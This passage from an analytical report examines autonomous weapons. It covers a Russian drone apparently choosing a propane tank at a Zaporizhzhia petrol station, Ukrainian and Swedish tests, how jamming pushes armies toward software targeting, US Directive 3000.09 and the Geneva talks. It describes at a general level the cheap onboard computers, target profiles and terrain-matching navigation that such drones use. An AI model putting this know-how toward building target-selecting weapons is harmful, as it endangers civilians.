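| No antenna for reaching an operator, and no radio signals from the group | Nobody was steering the drones by radio | A drone on a fixed route doesn't need an antenna either |
| A video camera and an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a minicomputer that costs a few hundred dollars | The drone could analyse pictures in flight | It might have used them only to navigate |
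| Pictures of the terrain in the computer's memory | The drone found its way by comparing the ground with the pictures | Navigation is not target selection |
| Code for recognising certain kinds of object, including propane tanks | The drone could pick out such an object and attack it | Whether it did so on this flight |

The code is the most important evidence. *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary*, a report in the Polish newspaper Rzeczpospolita, points out that the missing antenna would not by itself prove that the drone chose its target. Investigators could read the code only because the Russians had not encrypted it.

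The reporters saw and photographed the computers in two drones that had failed to explode, and Nvidia confirmed that the device in the photographs was its product. But the article did not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three civilians, so the evidence about that drone comes from Ukrainian officials, who represent one side in the war. Outlook India (2026) notes that Russia has not publicly confirmed that the drone selected its own target. Kateryna Bondar, an analyst at the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, said that if the findings are correct, this would be the first documented case of a Russian drone with such a system killing civilians.

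It seems well established that nobody was steering the drone by radio, and it probably carried software for choosing an aim point. The claim that it was heading for the propane tanks is still an inference from the code and from what was at the petrol station.

The drone failed to get round a building near the petrol station, according to The Insider, a Russian news outlet. A drone flying to fixed coordinates could have hit the same building, so the evidence doesn't show that the choice of target caused the deaths. A pilot watching the video might have steered round the building, or noticed the people and turned away. She might also have carried on, since her commanders had sent the drones to attack a petrol station in a city.

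People had already decided to strike the petrol station, so it is only partly true of this attack that "Machines are making decisions to strike," as Colonel Serhii Minaiev, who commands Zaporizhzhia's air defences, said. McAuliffe calls the attack a less comprehensive form of autonomous targeting for the same reason. Whether the drone was an autonomous weapon depends on what counts as the target. It was one if the target was a propane tank, because the software selected the tank. But if the target was the petrol station, the software only chose where to hit it, which is close to terminal guidance. Both descriptions fit the flight, which will make such weapons awkward to define in a policy or treaty.

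### Drones with more freedom to search

Russia's V2U drone may be able to select its own targets. The Russians reportedly began using it in early 2025, and Ukrainian analysts found a small Nvidia computer in recovered drones. The versions they recovered late that year no longer had equipment for communicating with an operator. McAuliffe concludes that the V2U can recognise objects, select a target and attack it without help after launch. Ukrainian intelligence thinks the drone compares camera pictures with stored photographs of the terrain so that it depends less on satellite navigation, which Ukraine also jams, according to International Business Times' *Russian Drone Guided Entirely by AI Killed Three Ukrainians*. This evidence concerns what the hardware and software could do, so it doesn't establish how often a V2U has chosen a target by itself or how often it has chosen badly.

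Ukraine has also experimented with such drones. A Ukrainian manufacturer has said that ten of its quadcopters flew towards the front line near Bakhmut two years ago with instructions to destroy everything they encountered, and that they killed two Russian soldiers. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026), which takes the story from New Scientist, describes it as a one-off. McAuliffe is cautious about the story because people reportedly programmed the drones beforehand, which makes it unclear whether the drones selected their own targets. In July 2026 Mykhailo Fedorov, then Ukraine's defence minister or recently out of the post, said that Ukraine had used a drone in occupied Crimea that chooses targets without a radio link, but had not mass-produced it.

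A Swedish test in January 2026 took place in much easier conditions. TechRadar reports that a small drone flew over a snow-covered range, found several objects, ranked an armoured engineering vehicle as the most valuable and dropped an explosive on it. The test was part of a BAE Systems Bofors programme and used software from the Swedish company Scaleout Systems. People set the mission's limits and pressed a button to begin it. There was a human on the loop, because a pilot stood by with a working link throughout, but the pilot did not intervene.

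According to a technical account under Scaleout's name, the temperature was −18 °C and the drone covered five kilometres. The drone used an Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano, which is closely related to the computer in the Russian drones, so the hardware for selecting targets is cheap and easy to find. The test showed that a small drone can find objects and rank them by a scale of value that people gave it. But vehicles stand out against snow, and a test range has no families or delivery vans, so the test couldn't show how the drone would behave in a town.

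### How jamming changes the calculation

The firm that checked a machine's work had to compare the cost of the check with the harm it prevented. On a jammed battlefield, the check may be impossible. Suppose h is the share of attacks that succeed when a pilot keeps control, s is the probability that her link survives for long enough, and a is the share that succeed when software selects the target. If a lost link always means a failed attack, an army gets more hits from the software when

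a > s × h

Suppose h is 0.8 and a is 0.3, so the software is much worse than a pilot with a working link. If the link survives nine times in ten, piloted drones succeed 72 per cent of the time and the army should keep its pilots. If it survives one time in four, they succeed only 20 per cent of the time, and the army gets 50 per cent more hits by letting the software choose targets. The software succeeds 30 per cent of the time in both cases, but in the second the pilot usually can't reach the drone.

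Mistakes affect the comparison between software and pilots only if the army counts them. Suppose a further 10 per cent of the drones with software hit something they shouldn't, while piloted drones never do. A commander who thinks a wrong hit cancels out a right one will score the software at 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2, the same as the pilots. If she gives less weight to wrong hits, she will choose the software. The people near the petrol station bear the harm and she may not, so her position is similar to that of a firm that pays for only a tenth of the damage its unchecked machine does.

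Jamming doesn't force an army to let drones select their own targets. Hindustan Times describes how both sides have found ways to keep a pilot connected. Russia was the first to use large numbers of drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, which nobody can jam. It has also used mesh networks, in which nearby drones relay one another's signals. Terminal guidance protects a drone from jamming over the last few hundred metres of its flight. Outlook India adds that resisting jamming and selecting targets are different abilities, since a drone can navigate without a link and still need a person to approve the attack.

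An armed drone that loses its link could break off the attack, as a delivery drone turns back, but the army may then lose the chance to stop a vehicle that will kill its soldiers an hour later. Armies give up this safe default because the harm from missing the target seems too great, even though the decision is no clearer.

The alternatives also have limits. A cable restricts where a drone can fly and may snag. Terminal guidance works only if the pilot finds the target before the link fails, so if jamming reaches farther out, she has to choose the target while the drone is farther from it. In the extreme case, she has to choose before launch, when she can give the drone only an area and a description of what to look for. Jamming therefore makes people decide earlier, when they know less about what they will hit.

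An army may also run short of people before it runs short of drones. In January 2026, Chinese state television showed what it said was one soldier controlling a swarm of more than 200 drones, though nobody has independently verified this. If each drone found a target in the same five minutes and the soldier spent 30 seconds on each, approving them all would take more than an hour and 40 minutes, even with a perfect radio link. A drone that doesn't transmit also avoids revealing where its operator is, which gives armies another reason to do without the link.

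Ukraine used more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions against targets in Russia in three months, according to a defence source cited in *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes* (Rozouvan, 2026). The Hornet can detect, track and attack targets autonomously, but we can't tell from the number of launches how often a person chose the target. McAuliffe thinks drones with autonomous functions are still a small percentage of the millions that both sides have used in the war. She worries that the incentives to use more of them will push aside human decisions about proportionality and the protection of civilians.

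### A class of object is not a lawful target

Autonomous weapons compare what their sensors detect with a target profile, a description of what to attack that may include shape, heat, movement or speed. A drone with a profile for propane tanks can learn to recognise them from thousands of pictures, and engineers can measure how often it is right. But even if it is right every time, recognising a tank doesn't establish whether the drone may attack it. In law, that depends largely on who is using the tank, what destroying it would achieve and who is nearby. One tank may supply an army's field kitchen, while an identical one supplies a petrol station where people are queuing.

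More training pictures of tanks won't fix this, because the tank's shape doesn't contain the missing information. Software that also looks for people, and aborts an attack when it sees someone within 50 metres, would be an improvement. But it would have missed people sheltering behind a wall, and somebody would have to decide whether the same rule should stop an attack on a missile launcher.

For some classes of target, recognition goes further towards deciding whether to attack. Civilians don't operate anti-aircraft radars, and an attack drone flying towards a city has nobody on board. Ukraine's defence ministry said in June 2026 that even against attack drones, an operator selects the target and gives the order before its new interceptor drones take over. Russia gave its software an ordinary civilian object to look for, almost the opposite of the Harpy's list of radars.

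If the manufacturer's account is correct, the quadcopters at Bakhmut followed the rule "Destroy everything you encounter". This rule is very easy to formalise because it assumes that everything in the area is a lawful target. A wounded soldier or a civilian who had stayed behind would have been a target too. Armies can therefore automate the selection of targets before anyone has written down the judgement that a careful commander would use.

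### Whether people have already decided

Some governments would say that people still make the decision, because they choose the area, the time and the kinds of target before launch. McAuliffe describes Russia's position in similar terms. Its officials consider a system to be under human control if people can alter it, switch it off or limit what it may attack, and they do not insist that somebody verify each target. Ukraine's defence ministry has rules that require people to verify targets in the final stage, but its tests in Crimea seem hard to reconcile with those rules.

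There are good reasons for this view. An artillery crew that fires at map coordinates may never see what it hits, and a cruise missile may fly for an hour after its last instructions, yet few people would deny that someone decided on those attacks. A drone that looks for a tank on arrival might even do less harm than a missile that hits the same spot whether or not the tank is still there.

Limits set by people can also improve accuracy more than better software can. Suppose a drone recognises 90 per cent of enemy lorries and mistakes 1 per cent of civilian lorries for them. If people send it to a small area with one enemy lorry and ten civilian ones, it will flag on average 0.9 enemy lorries and 0.1 civilian ones, so about nine in ten of the lorries it flags will be enemy lorries. If they send it to a region with one enemy lorry and 2,000 civilian ones, it will flag on average 0.9 enemy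 lorries and 20 civilian ones, so only about one in 23 will be an enemy lorry.

The argument is therefore strongest when the area is small, the search is short and the people who set the limits know what is there. It weakens as any of these changes, even if the software stays the same. A person who sends a drone to look for lorries across a whole region has decided very little about which lorry it will hit. The Swedish team knew what was on its test range. Whoever sent the drones to Zaporizhzhia knew there was a petrol station, but could not know who would be there when the drones arrived, because even from the front line the flight would have taken more than eight minutes at 100 kilometres an hour.

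Artillery has the same weakness over a shorter time, and the law doesn't accept "we couldn't see the people" as an excuse from a crew that shells a crowded street. If setting the area counts as making the decision, the people who set it must also answer for the foreseeable results. Those who sent six armed drones to a petrol station in a city could foresee that civilians would be nearby, whatever aim point the software chose.

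## The US directive on autonomous weapons and the Geneva talks

If the people who send out a weapon must answer for what it hits, the rules should specify how much those people have to decide. US policy is set out in Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced a 2012 version. The phrase "human in the loop" appears nowhere in the directive, although many people believe it requires one for every attack. The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator, and it sets out how officials can approve such a weapon.

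### What the directive requires

A weapon is "semi-autonomous" if its users intend it to attack only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a specific group, but a model of tank does not. An operator can select the formation and let the software decide when to fire and how to steer. If she tells the weapon to find any tank of a particular model, the weapon is selecting the targets. The table applies these definitions to some typical weapons.

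| Weapon | Class | Senior review |
|---|---|---|
| Drone that keeps tracking a vehicle its pilot has marked | Semi-autonomous | No |
| Automatic defence of a staffed base against a missile attack, with an operator who can stop it | Autonomous, operator-supervised | No |
| Loitering munition that searches an area for any radar | Autonomous | Yes |
| Drone that searches a town for any propane tank | Autonomous | Yes |

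Senior review means three top officials must approve the weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before the armed forces can use it. They check, among other things, that the design accounts for risks to people and objects that aren't targets. The weapon must also complete its attack within the time and area the commander intended. If it can't, it must break off or request the operator's input. A substantial change to its algorithms, targets or surroundings requires a new review. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the reviews in cases of urgent military need.

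The exemption for defensive systems covers some of the situations in which a person has the least time to think. It applies only if an operator supervises the system and the targets are equipment rather than people. People can still be killed under these conditions if the system misclassifies a target. In 2003, a Patriot battery killed two British airmen after its computer classified their aircraft as a missile.

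Even weapons exempt from senior review must go through realistic tests against opponents who adapt. The directive sets no maximum failure rate. It defines minimising failures as reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", not avoiding all risk by never firing. For weapons that go to senior review, the standard of testing depends on the harm an unintended attack could do. A firm deciding whether to check a machine's work reasons in a similar way, but it can often put a price on mistakes, while officials have to decide how many mistaken attacks are acceptable.

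### What "appropriate" leaves open

The directive requires all these weapons to be designed so that the people in charge can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Its glossary defines "specific target group" and "operating state", but not this phrase. CNAS (2023) pointed out that the wording had not changed since 2012 and was central to the American position at the United Nations. The Arms Control Association and Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the Pentagon for failing to clarify the phrase in the new version.

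The US directive mainly requires that autonomous weapons be designed to allow people to use their judgement. A separate clause requires those people to use the weapons "with appropriate care" and in accordance with the law of war. One commander might examine each target for an hour before approving it. Another might approve one target a minute from a list prepared by software. A third might choose a stretch of desert and let a drone attack any rocket launcher it finds there for the next 20 minutes. All three have exercised some judgement, but the directive doesn't specify which of them has exercised enough.

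One argument for flexible wording is that a ship under missile attack can't give each missile the attention that a strike on a house deserves. A numerical limit, such as 20 minutes and two square kilometres, would be easy for software to apply but might be needlessly strict at sea and far too loose in a crowded town. However, flexible wording makes it hard to show that anybody has broken the rule. "Appropriate" needs interpreting, much like "excessive" in the law on civilian harm, so officials must use their own judgement to decide how much judgement a weapon must leave to people.

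Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic notes that the policy binds only the Department of Defense. It does not cover the CIA, which has taken part in American drone strikes abroad.

### The targeting doctrine and the June memorandum

In April 2026 the Pentagon approved a new version of its targeting doctrine, the official procedures for deciding what to attack, but did not announce it. Bloomberg obtained the document and described it in a report carried by NDTV. According to the doctrine, a person now initiates actions, but a new chapter on the future envisages "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". This would move people from in the loop to on the loop. The chapter also suggests that the speed of war and the progress of America's adversaries "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems".

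The same document warns commanders against relying too heavily on AI without human oversight. It calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines" but doesn't supply them. It also holds commanders responsible for obeying the law of war, whatever automated tool they use.

When Bloomberg asked about the doctrine, a Pentagon official replied that "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. This does not necessarily contradict the doctrine, because the official was describing current practice and the chapter is about the future. But what the statement means depends on which decisions count as critical. The practice it describes also goes beyond what the directive requires, so officials could abandon it without changing the directive.

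According to Hindustan Times, a presidential memorandum signed on 5 June gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and required annual reviews after that. The same month, Weaver (2026) reported in *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence* that the president was directing the armed forces and national security agencies to adopt AI faster. In July, Tan (2026) argued in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that the definitions needed an update because nobody could agree on what "autonomous weapons" meant.

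The 90 days ended on 3 September, but it is unclear whether the Pentagon met the deadline. In October, Hindustan Times still described the directive by its existing definition and did not mention a new version. The Pentagon may have finished one without publishing it, as it did with the targeting doctrine. Until a new text appears, nobody outside the government can tell whether the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" remains or has a clearer meaning.

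### The text agreed in Geneva

International talks have run into the same difficulty. The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) is a United Nations framework that bans or restricts weapons considered indiscriminate or excessively injurious. Its 128 member states decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement. On the night of 4 September 2026, after three years of work by a group of government experts, they agreed on a set of elements for a possible instrument on lethal autonomous weapons. The text is not binding. It was still unpublished in October, so most of what is known about it comes from delegates and campaigners.

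The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft from the previous December, had described such a weapon as one that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention. On the last day of the talks the chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, said the definition depends on what a system can do, not on what it was designed to do, according to an automatic United Nations transcript. A weapon falls outside the definition if people have chosen a particular group of targets, but not if they have chosen only a category and left the weapon to find targets that fit it.

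The distinction between a group and a category closely matches the American one, but the emphasis on capability differs. Suppose a drone could find its own targets, but its army intends to use it only with a pilot who marks them. That intention can make it semi-autonomous under the American directive, while its capability should bring it within the Geneva definition on the chair's reading. Outsiders can also check capability more easily than intention, though still not easily. Hindustan Times points out that a drone with terminal guidance and one that selects its own targets may have the same airframe, camera and computer. The only evidence that distinguishes them may be software in the wreckage.

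The agreed text requires human control and judgement so that attacks comply with the law. It is less clear how much guidance the text gives on putting this into practice. In August, a working paper by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) described four measures in the draft as practical guidance on human judgement. At a meeting the week after the agreement, Panama's delegate regretted the loss of guidance on applying judgement and control in practice, but the chair said the text specifies how people exercise them, according to an automatic transcript (United Nations, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*). The agreed text may have kept only some of the measures.

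Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) gives the fullest list of the late changes. The final version no longer mentions ethical considerations or the design and development of weapons. It also leaves out predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability, all of which the August draft required. Human Rights Watch blames Russia and the United States, among others, for weakening the text, but doesn't say which country asked for each deletion.

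The American directive already requires the Pentagon's AI to be reliable and traceable, and its weapons to use technology that the relevant staff can explain, so American officials don't seem to consider these demands impossible. *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, says that the United States and Russia prefer national guidelines to binding international rules. A government can revise or waive its own guidelines without other countries' agreement. The report also says that Washington sought flexibility over how people exercise judgement.

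### What each side wants

Countries can interpret the agreement's requirement differently. Turkey put on record that the references to control and human judgement create no new legal standard and don't require constant, direct control in every phase of a weapon's use. Italy's delegate said that people could exercise judgement and control "directly or indirectly". If choosing the area and the kind of target counts as indirect control, many drones that select their own targets could meet the requirement.

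Russia accepts that human control helps ensure compliance with the law, but wants each state to decide what form that control takes. Its delegate said that existing law already applies to weapons with AI and that there were no convincing arguments for further prohibitions. He also claimed, without offering evidence, that autonomous weapons could reduce harm. The American delegate called for more work on how existing law applies and for voluntary exchanges about national practice.

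The Red Cross wants a treaty that bans unpredictable autonomous weapons and those designed or used to target people directly. In its August paper, it also recommends allowing the rest to attack only "military objectives by nature" (summarised in ICRC, 2026). An anti-aircraft radar is military by nature, whereas a petrol station becomes a military objective only because of how people use it. The restriction would therefore limit autonomous weapons to targets that a sensor has some chance of recognising as military. Commanders would still have to consider who was nearby, but software would not have to determine how people were using an ordinary object.

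Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaigners, wants binding rules that guarantee "meaningful human control". According to Watson's *Uno erzielt Fortschritt bei Einschränkung von «Killer-Robotern»* (2026), the coalition's director, Nicole van Rooijen, called the text's affirmation of human control the decisive point but complained that several states had watered the document down. "Meaningful" would probably set a higher standard than "appropriate", but it also needs interpreting. A treaty would have to explain what the person in control must know, how much time they must have and whether they must be able to call off the attack.

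Britain welcomed the September agreement and asked for a new mandate that could "command broad support", but did not say whether the mandate should lead to a treaty. It also has plans for autonomous targeting. *Autonomous military targeting* (Overton, 2026), published by Action on Armed Violence, raises concerns about human control and civilian casualties under these plans, and criticises the Ministry of Defence for failing to record civilian harm. Without such records, the ministry would find it hard to show whether autonomous targeting had made strikes safer.

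### The November conference

The members met again from 16 to 20 November to decide what to do with the text. Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, had proposed starting negotiations on rules to prevent or limit killing by machines without human control. The previous month, 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee had called for negotiations. But such a majority can't force a decision under the CCW, and the United States, Russia and Israel opposed committing to binding rules, according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026). Russia's procedural objections also led to several meetings being cancelled.

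In the early hours of 21 November, the conference gave the expert group two more years to produce an instrument. The members agreed on the word "develop" because some delegations would not accept "negotiate", as Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports. The group will also recommend whether the instrument should be binding. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) quotes the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, calling the outcome a "significant achievement" and insisting that a treaty was still possible. The Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity. Beatrice Fihn of the advocacy group Lex International told reporters that the decision amounted to "pushing the can down the road for two more years" (CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*).

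The outcome is better than more open-ended discussion, because the group now has to produce an instrument. But the group still decides by consensus, so any state that wants to keep "human judgement" vague can block more precise wording.

### If the problem is reliability

A dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, the maker of the language model Claude, shows why the reason for requiring a person to make the decision matters. Early in 2026 the Pentagon pressed AI companies to let it use their models for all lawful purposes. Hindustan Times reports that Anthropic refused two uses, mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. According to NDTV, the company insisted that the technology was not yet reliable enough for such weapons and that people should make the final decision to use force.

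The Pentagon's demand implies that the law, rather than a supplier, should set the limits. Since the directive allows autonomous weapons after review, officials would decide whether a model was reliable enough. Officials answer to an elected government and know how they plan to use the weapon, but the supplier may know more about how its model fails. A supplier can also refuse to sell its model for a use it considers unsafe, though this protects nobody if a less cautious competitor takes the contract.

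The refusal is also narrower than it may seem. The American military used Claude in Iran to rank targets for people to approve, which is different from letting it attack on its own. A small drone that looks for one class of object doesn't need a large language model. The Russian drones recovered in Zaporizhzhia, for example, carried only a cheap minicomputer.

The word "yet" makes Anthropic's argument about reliability temporary. If a machine eventually made fewer and less serious mistakes than people in the same conditions, this reason for keeping a person would no longer apply. Insisting on human approval might then lead to more deaths. If people wrongly attacked 20 targets in 1,000 strikes and a machine wrongly attacked ten, someone who cared only about accuracy would choose the machine.

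It would be hard to show that a machine had reached that point, since testers would need thousands of realistic trials without a mistake to be confident that fewer than one attack in 1,000 would be a mistake. The directive requires tests against adaptive opponents to account for enemies changing their tactics, but the tests can include only the tricks that testers think of. For now, then, reliability is a strong reason to keep people involved in ground attacks near civilians. It is a weaker reason at sea or in air defence, where there may be fewer civilians to hit.

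### If somebody has to answer

Even if machines improved, the demand that a person answer for a killing would remain, because a machine can't stand trial or owe a victim's family an explanation. In March, campaigners welcomed a passage in the draft stating that responsibility and accountability cannot pass to machines (Stop Killer Robots' *Box V* (2026)). They argued that people can be meaningfully responsible only if they have meaningful control, which includes understanding how the weapon works (Stop Killer Robots (2026)).

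The argument is strong, but it doesn't prove that someone must approve every target. A commander can answer for the foreseeable results of launching a weapon into a chosen area, as with artillery. If she sent a drone with a known weakness into a busy town, she should answer for the deaths. If the drone attacked an ambulance because of a fault that no test had revealed, blaming her would look like scapegoating. Her government could still accept responsibility and pay compensation, but no person would be answerable.

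Predictability matters for accountability as well as accuracy, because a weapon might have a lower error rate than a human crew and still fail in ways its commander couldn't anticipate. Traceability also matters, because investigators need to find out whether the commander, the data or the manufacturer was at fault. The delegates deleted both from the Geneva text, which made it harder to say what a person must know before she can fairly be held responsible.

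Some objections would remain even if the weapon were accurate and a commander were willing to answer for it. In *Preserving human control over the use of force*, the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) calls for people to keep control of life-and-death decisions "whatever the context". The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, calls lethal autonomous weapons "morally repugnant". Governments that share this view have a reason to ban machines from targeting people even if the weapons perform well in tests.

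Having a person approve each target doesn't guarantee accountability either, as the Kabul strike showed. An officer who approves a target every minute from an outdated database may prevent few mistakes, and it would be unfair to hold her alone responsible for the ones she misses. To be accountable for the decision, she would need enough information to judge the target, enough time to use it and the authority to refuse.
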